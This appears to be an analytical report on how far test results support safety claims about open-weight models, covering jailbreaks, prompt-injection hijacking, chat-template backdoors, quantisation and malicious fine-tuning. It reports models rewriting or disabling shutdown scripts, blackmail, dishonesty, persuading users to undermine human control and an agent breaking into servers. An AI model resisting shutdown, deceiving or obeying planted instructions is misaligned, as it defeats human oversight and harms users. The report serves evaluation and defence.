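Even the best of the 30 public jailbreaks that CAISI tried tended to make GLM-5.2's answers to malicious hacking requests less detailed. CAISI measured detail by the share of request-relevant keywords in each answer, using a separate list for each question. This measure is a useful check on compliance rates, because a jailbroken model may agree to help but give a useless answer.

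GLM-5.2 looks much more robust than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but this may partly reflect the attacks used on each. A single public jailbreak completely defeated DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards, but its author had written it for a closely related DeepSeek model, while CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with jailbreaks from a general collection. Someone might write an equally effective jailbreak for GLM-5.2. The prefill tests on 50 models found a similar gap between generic attacks and attacks tailored to one model.

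In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the US models CAISI tested, with and without jailbreaks. It answered them less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, but not whether their answers were correct. The results therefore support the claim that GLM-5.2 answers more sensitive biology questions than those US models, but not that it gives more help with biological weapons.

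CAISI calls its prompt-only results a "lower bound" and warns that safeguards for open-weight models, however robust, "can be circumvented when self-hosted". It tested every model only with its trained refusals in place. So although CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where it could have changed anything, its attacker had only level 1 access, and self-hosting didn't make this a level 4 or 5 test.

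### A test before the weights came out

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published between those dates, reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the testers gave the model its initial access.

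Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only some of their tests. The failure they found is still evidence about the weights, because if the hosted model attempts an attack when asked, someone with the weights can ask for the same thing. If K3 had refused every task, the institutes would have learned little about the downloadable version, because they could not have been sure whether the refusals came from the model or from protections around it.

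### One model with and without its filter

Agarwal later tested K3 in two setups that show how large this difference can be. One was Moonshot's hosted service, with its filter active and the model's reasoning on. The other was a different company's service running the official weights, with no outside filter and reasoning off. The audit used XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and harmless ones that a cautious model might wrongly refuse.

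| Setup | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service, with filter | 98% | 70% |
| Official weights, no filter | 86.5% | 4% |

People who download K3's weights get a model that is less safe and far more useful than the hosted service, which looks very safe but extremely overcautious when tested alone. The hosted service returned empty answers to most of the harmless prompts, which suggests that its filter caused the apparent overcaution. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the run inventory at the end of the audit gives different XSTest figures from the main text.

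The cause of other differences in behaviour is harder to identify, because the two setups differed in reasoning as well as filtering. K3 attempted blackmail in 4 percent of runs on Moonshot's service and in 22 to 26 percent on the unfiltered weights, depending on the grader. Its honesty score on MASK fell from 0.94 to 0.51. Turning off reasoning might explain much of this, since doing so made gpt-oss-120b much less safe in the prefill tests. A third setup, with reasoning on and no filter, would have separated the two causes.

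DeepSeek commissioned a more systematic comparison from Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. It was published in November 2026 and covered a newer version of DeepSeek's model, V4 Pro 0813. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings, and the two sides agreed the fee in advance. Those terms make the results more credible than a developer's own tests, although DeepSeek still chose the evaluator.

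*DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* (范, 2026), a Taiwanese news story, reports that Concordia AI tested the model through an API in five areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Adaptive jailbreaks, which the attacker adjusts to the model's responses, lowered its safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails then improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. If the two ranges are on the same scale, the guardrails recovered less than half of the loss in the area where they helped least.

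The guardrails also affected the model's behaviour when no attacker was involved. In tests of whether it would resist being switched off, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes similar behaviour in another group's tests in October. DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions in those tests, but it could still disable software meant to shut it down. Concordia AI warns that the model often recognised it was being tested, which makes the shutdown results harder to interpret.

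With both sets of figures, readers can choose the one that applies to them. A company that installs the same guardrails can use the 12 percent figure. Someone assessing what strangers might do with the weights needs the 40 percent figure and the scores without guardrails.

### What each test supports

The table lists the main results about refusals and the claim each supports. "Trained refusals" means the testers added no outside filter.

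| Tester | Model | Access level | Safeguards active | Attack class | Result | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | Trained refusals and any on DeepSeek's API | None | All requests blocked | "Blocks direct harmful requests" |
| Struppek and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 to 3 | Same | Public jailbreak, false authority, prefill | 98–100% success | "A user with 15 minutes can get past the refusals" |
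| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 1 | Trained refusals | Best of 30 public jailbreaks | Most overt hacking requests refused | "Resists these jailbreaks when the request is openly malicious" |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 1 | Trained refusals | None | No refusals in 10 exploit tasks | "Assists with exploit development" |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1 | Trained refusals, outside DeepSeek's own service | Repeated requests | Occasional refusals overcome | "Refusals on hacking tasks rarely stop a user who asks again" |
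| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | 1 | Those on the hosted model | None | Attempted exploits and attacks | "Attempts cyberattacks when asked" |
| Agarwal | Kimi K3 | 1 | Trained refusals, reasoning off | None | 86.5% of unsafe prompts refused | "Refuses most plainly unsafe prompts without a filter" |
| Concordia AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | API | Tested with and without guardrails | Adaptive jailbreaks | Scores fell 40–65 points; guardrails added 18–47 | "Resistance to jailbreaks depends heavily on added guardrails" |

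None of these testers changed the chat template or the weights, so the failures carry over to self-hosters but the refusals may not.

### Comparing open models with filtered ones

Many of these tests also compare open models with closed ones, and the closed models usually do much better. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for US reference models. In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues gave six models 1,849 hacking prompts. An open-weight model gave offensive and usable answers to 44 percent of them, while every closed model did so for less than 16 percent and the best two for less than 1 percent.

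Such gaps can come from the weights, the filters or both. Let m be the share of requests that get a harmful answer from a model on its own, and f the share of those answers that its filter stops. The product as a whole then gives harmful answers at a rate of

m × (1 − f)

A harmful-answer rate of 8 percent could come from a model that gives harmful answers 8 percent of the time and has no working filter, or from one that gives them 80 percent of the time and has a filter that stops nine in ten. The two products would look the same in a test. If the developers published the weights, users could run the second model without its filter, and it would give harmful answers ten times as often as the first.

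CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with filtered US models reflects the choice facing someone who wants to misuse a model. They have to get past Anthropic's filters to misuse Claude Opus 4.8, but they can download GLM-5.2 and run it without any filters.

Different questions need different pairs of configurations:

| Question | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Which is easier to misuse today? | With its filters | Without filters |
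| Which company trained better refusals? | Without filters | Without filters |
| Which hosted service is safer for customers? | With its filters | With the host's filters |

The results needed for the middle row are the hardest to find, because outsiders can't normally switch off a closed model's filters. CAISI had unfiltered versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for its capability tests. Running the refusal tests on those versions would have shown how much of the American lead came from training. The 2025 evaluation offered another way to measure this, since one of its four US models was gpt-oss, which has open weights like DeepSeek's models. Running them all on the same servers would have removed the filters from both sides of the comparison.

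The same problem can make an open model look safer. 范 reports that V4 Pro 0813 with guardrails was at least as safe as similar open-weight models in Concordia AI's tests. That would be evidence about DeepSeek's training only if the other models had equivalent guardrails or DeepSeek's ran without them.

Hidden reasoning, like filters, can make comparisons between open-weight and closed models unfair. Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared Claude Opus 4.8 with three open-weight models and found that part of the gap between them came from the reasoning text. The final answers were often acceptable while the reasoning contained the secret or forbidden content. That counts as a failure for a self-hosted model, but if a closed model's provider hides some of its reasoning, a tester can't grade the two models on the same material. A fair comparison would report two scores, one for final answers alone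 and one for everything the user can see.

Refusals can prevent a comparison. The Next Web reports that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. This is evidence that the service resists such requests, but a low score caused by refusals would not have measured the model's hacking ability. The result also doesn't show whether the refusals came from the weights or from filters around them.

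Closed models don't always resist attack either. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can respond by changing the model or adding a filter, so within weeks of a test, a hosted service may be harder or easier to attack than the results suggest. Downloaded weights stay the same, so tests of them don't go out of date in this way, but attack success rates can only rise as people find and share better attacks. Comparisons between the two should give the date of each test and the exact version of each model.

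## Safety behaviour the user has reason to keep

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's servers, and the company's security team used language models to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that commercial APIs refused requests containing real attack commands, so the team finished the work on its own copy of GLM-5.2. The team had good reason to want fewer refusals, but it was also giving the model text written by an attacker and would not have wanted the model to obey instructions in that text.

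Some safety behaviours protect the person who controls inference. These include ignoring an attacker's instructions, telling the user the truth, taking care with their files and stopping when told to. A self-hoster could train these behaviours away about as easily as refusals, but would normally have no reason to. Refusing to discuss an attack restrains the user instead, so someone who wants the forbidden help has a motive to remove that behaviour.

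This changes which test results matter. For a restraining behaviour, the risk at a given access level is the worst case over everything the user can set. For a protecting behaviour, let u be the configuration the user actually runs, and a any text that an outsider manages to put in front of the model. The risk is then

max over a of P(harm | u, a)

The user isn't trying to cause the harm, so the maximum no longer runs over the configuration u. A developer can therefore honestly claim some protection for downloadable weights as long as u is close to the configuration the developer tested, even though anyone could remove that protection.

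### Two hard cases

The claim that a model is honest covers honesty towards whoever controls inference and honesty towards that person's customers. The first will probably survive self-hosting, but the second may not. Suppose a shop runs a sales chatbot on its own servers and writes the system prompt. The shop benefits when the model gives the manager accurate stock figures, so it has reason to keep that behaviour. But it may want the model to tell customers that an expired warranty is still valid, which an honest model would decline to do. If the shop removes the model's honesty towards customers, they can't restore it, because they can only type messages. Tests such as MASK, which apply pressure through the prompt, are closer to measuring honesty towards customers.

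The other case has no third party. A lonely person runs a companion chatbot at home, and its constant flattery leaves them more isolated. A model that disagreed with them, or suggested they talk to a friend, would protect them. But they may find this annoying and write a system prompt that stops it. A behaviour that serves a user's interests can therefore still be removed, because it lasts only if the user wants it when choosing the settings. On a commercial companion app, the company chooses the settings, and the same behaviour restrains the company, which may earn more from people who can't stop talking to the model.

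For each kind of deployment, a developer has to ask who controls inference and whether that person would rather be without the safety behaviour. The answer can change from one deployment to another, so the developer can't sort behaviours into fixed lists of those users would keep and those they would remove.

### Hijacking tests on GLM-5.2

An agent that reads e-mail or documents for its user may come across instructions that an outsider planted. If the agent follows them, the outsider has hijacked it. This attacker has less access than anyone on the five-level scale, since they can't message the model and can only leave text where it will read it.

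CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its private benchmark HijackEval, in which a model works in a simulated office with e-mails, calendar entries and documents. The testers hid attacks in all three places and used four malicious tasks. For each model and each combination of task and hiding place, they used one set of scenarios to choose the most effective of 31 public attacks, then measured its success on another set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

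CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. This evidence is more limited because it covers only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs. As in CAISI's refusal tests, only the closed models had filters, which may explain some of their advantage.

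The tailored attacks are still the more important test for an open-weight model, because an attacker can download the same weights and practise on them in private for as long as they like, without an account that anyone could ban. They do have to guess the victim's system prompt and tools. CAISI's results support the claim that GLM-5.2 "resisted 31 public hijacking attacks in its recommended configuration", but not the claim that it can't be hijacked.

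### Changes the user never chose

A developer's safety claim assumes that the user's configuration resembles the tested one. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company and may not know how it runs them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied 29 such companies in the last quarter of 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Prices for the same model tended to stay close to a common reference, while speed, context length, supported API options and error handling varied more. The study shows that customers can't tell from a model's name how a host runs it, but it didn't measure safety.

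Customers can't easily check whether an API serves the model it advertises. *AgentProv* (2026) compares three methods of auditing this. All three accepted 8-bit copies of two models as equivalent to the originals. Two rejected both 4-bit copies, and the third rejected only one. The researchers also added a safety prompt, as a host might, without changing the weights. One method then raised a false alarm in four of six cases and another in all six. An alarm may therefore mean that the host has swapped or compressed the model, or only that it has added harmless instructions.

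A wrong chat template is probably the simplest mistake a host can make. To resist hijacking, a model has to distinguish its user's instructions from text fetched by a tool, and it presumably relies partly on the special tokens that separate them. A host that omits or mislabels those tokens removes that cue. The template studies covered earlier measured refusals and self-descriptions, not hijacking, so the size of this effect is unknown.

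### Compressed copies

Hosts and self-hosters often run quantised models, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Most people check only whether such a copy still answers well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether that check is enough to judge safety, using 51 combinations of model and number format across six models with at most about 7 billion parameters. Of 11 copies made with two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, seven kept or improved their quality scores while their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a copy of Llama 3.2 1B whose quality score had risen by 8 points. Refusal rates changed much less in copies in the widely used GGUF file format, shifting by under 3 points at 5, 6 and 8 bits.

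Compression doesn't always weaken refusals. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared the 4-bit copies of three small models with their originals. After a prefill, the 4-bit Qwen2.5 3B gave harmful answers to 24.2 percent of requests, up from 18.0 percent for the original. The 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts (34.8 percent, down from 45.0), but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change.

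To find out why, Kaya added random noise to the weights of the two affected models, with the same overall size as the rounding error. The noise shifted behaviour by up to several points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding error reversed the shift in behaviour. The effect depends on the exact pattern of rounding, and nobody can predict it from the number of bits, so each copy needs its own comparison with the original.

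A host can also leave the weights unchanged and compress the cache, where the software stores intermediate results for the text so far. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports HarmBench results for six models. With a 2-bit cache, each model complied with between 50 and 96 percent of the requests it had previously refused. At 4 bits, Mixtral complied with 15.8 percent of the requests it had previously refused, but its overall refusal rate rose from 37.5 to 38.4 percent, so it must have begun refusing others. Kaya found a similar pattern with 8-bit weights, where 3 to 10 percent of answers changed label but the overall rate barely moved. Counting only lost refusals can therefore make compression look more dangerous than it is.

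All three studies measure safety mainly by refusals, so resistance to hijacking and acceptance of shutdown may not change in the same way. Before testing its 8-bit copy of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran a common check for setup errors by reproducing the developer's scores on two capability benchmarks. Kadadekar's findings imply that this check would catch a badly broken copy but could miss one that had lost only safety behaviour. CAISI's results are probably still sound, because 8-bit copies changed little in both Kadadekar's and Kaya's tests.

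### Kimi K3 on two hosts

A customer who switches hosts for a better price can change several of these settings at once. Agarwal's August 2026 audit of Kimi K3, published by Anzen Research, shows how much behaviour can differ as a result. The table adds the audit's persuasion results to the blackmail and honesty figures given earlier.

| Test | Moonshot's service (filter and reasoning on) | Other host (neither) |
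|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, share of runs | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score on MASK (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Tried to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Tried to persuade users of something plainly harmful | 0% | 58% |

The two persuasion rows are relevant to the deceptive shop because they measure whether a model will argue for an objectionable aim. An operator who wanted such arguments would get far more of them from the second host. The blackmail row covers behaviour that hardly any company would want from its own agent.

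Chance can't explain gaps this large, though their cause is much less certain. With 100 runs per scenario, the 95 percent confidence interval for the blackmail rate on Moonshot's service goes up to only 9.9 percent.

The filter may explain much of why Moonshot's service looked well behaved in these tests. It blanked many answers to the harmless XSTest prompts, and if it did the same here, the service would look better because empty answers contain no blackmail, lies or persuasion. Agarwal doesn't report how many answers were empty in these tests.

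Reasoning may account for less than the gpt-oss results suggest. Turning it off raised Grok 4 Fast's dishonesty rate on MASK by 16 points, but K3's honesty score fell by 43. Reasoning can also make a model less safe. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, using the same weights in both modes. Unsafe answers were 1.7 to 9.1 points more common with reasoning on at every size, although the difference for the largest model (8 billion parameters) fell just short of statistical significance.

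The audit also relied on a single auditor and on single exchanges without tools. Its list of runs describes the 22 to 26 percent range for blackmail as the difference between the two setups, but the main text gives both figures for the unfiltered setup. In 91 percent of the blackmail runs on the unfiltered weights, K3's output stated that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in real use. The audit is strong evidence that results from Moonshot's service don't describe K3 on other hosts, but it only weakly indicates which setting causes the difference.

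### DeepSeek's shutdown script

The same doubts apply to the shutdown result for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. The model rewrote the script 40 percent of the time without guardrails and 12 percent of the time with them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives both figures as simple rates, but Concordia AI's own summary describes the first as a share of "relevant cases", a narrower group than all runs.

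In *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, Faisal (2026) describes giving the model a task in a work environment that contained a script for switching it off afterwards. In one run, the model changed the script to print a message that it had suppressed the shutdown, and carried on working. Faisal also reports that 80 percent of the runs without guardrails showed signs that the model had detected that it was being tested.

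Concordia AI's summary doesn't give the number of cases, which affects how certain the comparison is. With 25 cases in each condition, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be about 23 to 59 percent without guardrails and 4 to 30 percent with them, which overlap. With 50 cases each, the intervals would be about 28 to 54 percent and 6 to 24 percent, and would not overlap. The summary also doesn't describe the guardrails. They may have made the model less inclined to resist, or they may only have blocked some of its attempts from outside, in which case the weights would be just as prone to resist with guardrails as without them.

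Another test suggests that users can supply some of this protection themselves. In October 2026, Reuters reported on tests of a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure was 2 percent. Self-hosters don't get DeepSeek's guardrails, but they can add a similar instruction to the system prompt, and they have good reason to keep it there. Such an instruction won't always be enough. In another Fangcun test, the same model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite orders not to interfere with it.

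These tests support the claim that DeepSeek's recent models sometimes resist shutdown and that the surrounding setup strongly affects how often. A company can't infer from them how often its own agent would resist.

### Tampered chat templates

Someone other than the user can also remove protection deliberately. Developers usually publish full-size weights, and volunteers make many of the smaller copies that people run at home. A copy in the GGUF format contains the chat template as well as the weights, so whoever makes it also controls the template. Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026.

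Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, studied what a malicious distributor could do with a model's chat template, a small program that runs on every request. The distributor can alter the template so that it adds hidden instructions to the model's input whenever a certain phrase appears, and otherwise works normally. The attack leaves the weights unchanged, and its victim is the person who downloaded the file.

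The researchers tested 18 models from seven families. With a tampered template, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 percent when the phrase appeared, and the wrong answers were fluent and plausible. Without the phrase, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of normal on average, so a user who tried the model first would probably notice nothing. In a test with a shopping agent, the model completed the purchase as usual but also sent the customer's payment details to the attacker in all four runs with the phrase. It sent the attacker nothing in three runs without the phrase.

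Resistance to hijacking doesn't help much here. A hijacker's text arrives in a document, and a well-trained model has learned not to obey instructions found there, but a tampered template puts its text where the model expects the system's instructions. Almost none of the hijacking defences tested made much difference, and the one that clearly weakened the attack on one model also stopped that model from completing any ordinary tasks. A developer could therefore truthfully report excellent resistance to hijacking for a model that follows an attacker's instructions when someone else distributes its weights with a tampered template.

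Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the tampered files. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to the platform and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the study came out. If the developer has published an official template, the basic precaution is to compare it with the one in the downloaded file. Some differences are legitimate, such as a company's own safety instructions, so someone still has to read them. A user who finds an unexplained difference should not rely on the developer's test results for that file.

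## Claims about capability with the safeguards removed

Anyone who has a model's weights can bypass its refusals with a prefill or remove them by training, so a developer who publishes the weights can't promise that the model will keep refusing. The developer may instead claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Refusals matter much less if the model can't produce working instructions for a nerve agent, for example.

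### Why settings can't supply missing knowledge

Anything useful in an answer must come from the weights, from text the user supplies, or from luck. A template, system prompt or prefill can stop a model from refusing, but the only facts it adds are those the user writes into it. Decoding settings add no facts, because they only affect which of the model's candidate tokens is selected.

A correct guess is little help if nobody can tell that it is correct. Suppose a laboratory procedure depends on 20 choices between two options, and the model doesn't know the right option for any of them. Random guessing would get all 20 right about once in a million tries (2^20 = 1,048,576), and the user would have to test the versions in a laboratory to find the correct one.

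Hacking is different, because a program can often check at once whether an attack worked. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker searching downloaded software for flaws could make that many tries, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not. A developer who claims that a model can't hack therefore needs to say how many tries the claim covers.

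A model can still get knowledge it lacks from documents in its input, tools such as web search, or further training. A self-hoster can use all of these, so a claim that a model can't do something holds only for the tools and amount of training the testers allowed.

A safeguard-removed test measures what a model can do once its refusals are gone. Testers have to remove the refusals because a refusal and a wrong answer both score zero. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, gpt-oss-120b scored 0 as released because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20 percent.

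### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much of a model's apparent safety comes from its refusals. For each model, the researchers, who work at FAR.AI, estimated

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Compliance is the share of 283 openly dangerous biology questions that the model answers. The safety gap is accuracy multiplied by compliance without the safeguards, minus the same product with them.

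The researchers tested five Llama 3 chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They removed the refusals by fine-tuning the models on only 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. On all but the largest model, they also did so by editing the weights directly. Removing the refusals hardly changed accuracy, which rose from about 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous questions, while the altered ones complied with up to 95 percent.

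At 95 percent compliance, the product would be 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest, compared with less than 0.05 for most of the original models. A developer who tested only the original models would have seen roughly the same low score at every size and missed that ability increased with size.

These figures are rough because the product combines willingness to answer dangerous questions with accuracy on harmless ones, so it overstates the danger if models are less accurate on the dangerous details. The multiple-choice format also inflates weak models' scores. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio. The smallest Llama's 55 percent may therefore reflect little real knowledge, in which case the gap grows faster with size than the product suggests.

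Removing the safeguards by fine-tuning usually lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while direct editing hardly affected them. A tester who used only fine-tuning might therefore underestimate what the model can do without its safeguards.

### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

FAR.AI removed refusals but didn't try to make the models better at anything dangerous. Wallace and colleagues did both before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and called the method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To estimate what such an attacker could achieve, they trained gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system.

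Training that rewarded compliance brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. For biology, the researchers also trained it to search the web as it reasoned, and gave it public and internal biology datasets. The model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they used o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, to insert errors into published protocols for the model to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

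They compared the result with o3, using a version without refusals for biology, and with three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. SecureBio, a non-profit, helped run another set of biology tests.

| Tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally best, though often by little |
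| Four biology tests with SecureBio | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both at 0 without hints | Not compared |

The hacking training achieved very little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Web browsing helped the model make progress only 4 percent of the time. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches. Training on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3 did not help either.

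In the comparison with other open-weight models, only gpt-oss received malicious fine-tuning, which might have improved the others too. The comparison may therefore have overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, which strengthens the finding that it added little.

OpenAI also used the results to argue that gpt-oss was below "High" capability. In biology, its risk policy defines High as the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, so the argument is

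ability of fine-tuned gpt-oss ≤ ability of o3 < High

The first step is only approximately true, since gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's tests and slightly beat it on one of OpenAI's. It also assumes the training brought out nearly all of the model's capability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets, better tools, or further training on documents OpenAI had filtered out might have achieved more. The second step depends on how far below High o3 was, and OpenAI has not published a threshold that would show this.

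The conclusion about release in the abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* changed slightly between versions. The 2025 abstract reports that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, instead describes the net new harm from the release as "limited".

### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method before the release. One of them, the non-profit evaluator METR, published an account of its review in October 2025. METR had seen an early draft with results for a different model, o4-mini, and details of the training data. It was limited to recommending changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published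 account, and METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so the claim that o3 was below High depended heavily on this test. METR asked for training data closer to the test, and OpenAI added protocols with inserted errors. OpenAI also fixed a version of the test that had overestimated performance.

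The main disagreement was over the threshold for classifying a model as High. METR asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it makes a "holistic" judgement from test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasons for them.

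Outsiders can therefore assess the claim that fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of these tests, but they have to take the claim that it fell below the High threshold largely on trust. METR's review supports how OpenAI tried to bring out the model's abilities, but METR never saw the threshold, so it can't confirm that the model fell below it.

METR also identified an attacker that OpenAI's assumptions didn't cover. A biology company with greater resources might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the new weights, which someone else could then misuse.

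### Inkling

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. That July, the American AI company Thinking Machines released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports tests of "refusal-suppressed variants" for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

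Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that the company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests. It reports that these versions gave no new help with dangerous tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. FAR.AI, given early access to Inkling, tested for the same kinds of risk and found no ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models already allowed.

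This is plausible, because Inkling was not the strongest open-weight model available. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer work that is relevant to hacking, Inkling scored 63.8 percent, while GLM-5.2 scored 82.7 percent. But Thinking Machines published no scores for the altered versions, so readers can't check how close the comparison was.

The company describes training the models only to comply with requests, though it calls this a study of "worst-case capabilities". OpenAI, by contrast, trained gpt-oss both to comply and to be better at biology and hacking. The Inkling result is therefore stronger evidence about an attacker who removes the refusals than about one who spends a million dollars teaching the model new skills.

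### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

OpenAI and Thinking Machines measured what their models could do after training. A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data, the large body of text it first learns from.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of keywords to find documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two keywords, about 8 percent of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the keywords had flagged. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

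The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The models still substantially resisted this training after 10,000 steps, over ten times as many as safeguards added after pretraining withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring back the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the other safeguards.

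This barrier is modest in absolute terms, as the researchers point out. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. At a hypothetical price of $3 per processor-hour, that is about $100, a tiny fraction of the budget OpenAI assumed. Good data may be harder to get than computing time. Creating the harmless WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and dangerous data would probably require rarer expertise.

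Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that scrambles the model's processing of harmful material prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with supplied passages. The claim that a filtered model "lacks knowledge of biological threats" can therefore be true even if the model is useful to someone who has the right papers.

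Filtering training data seems to suit precise facts that appear in few documents. It works less well for general tendencies, such as writing toxic text, and nobody has shown that it can separate offensive hacking from ordinary programming. Thinking Machines also raises the possibility that a capable model could work out the filtered knowledge by reasoning.

Filtering out only part of the hazardous training data may do little to reduce a model's capability. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that cut. Filtering also has limits in models built for biology. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that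 infect humans, other animals and plants, but other researchers improved some of the model's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes.

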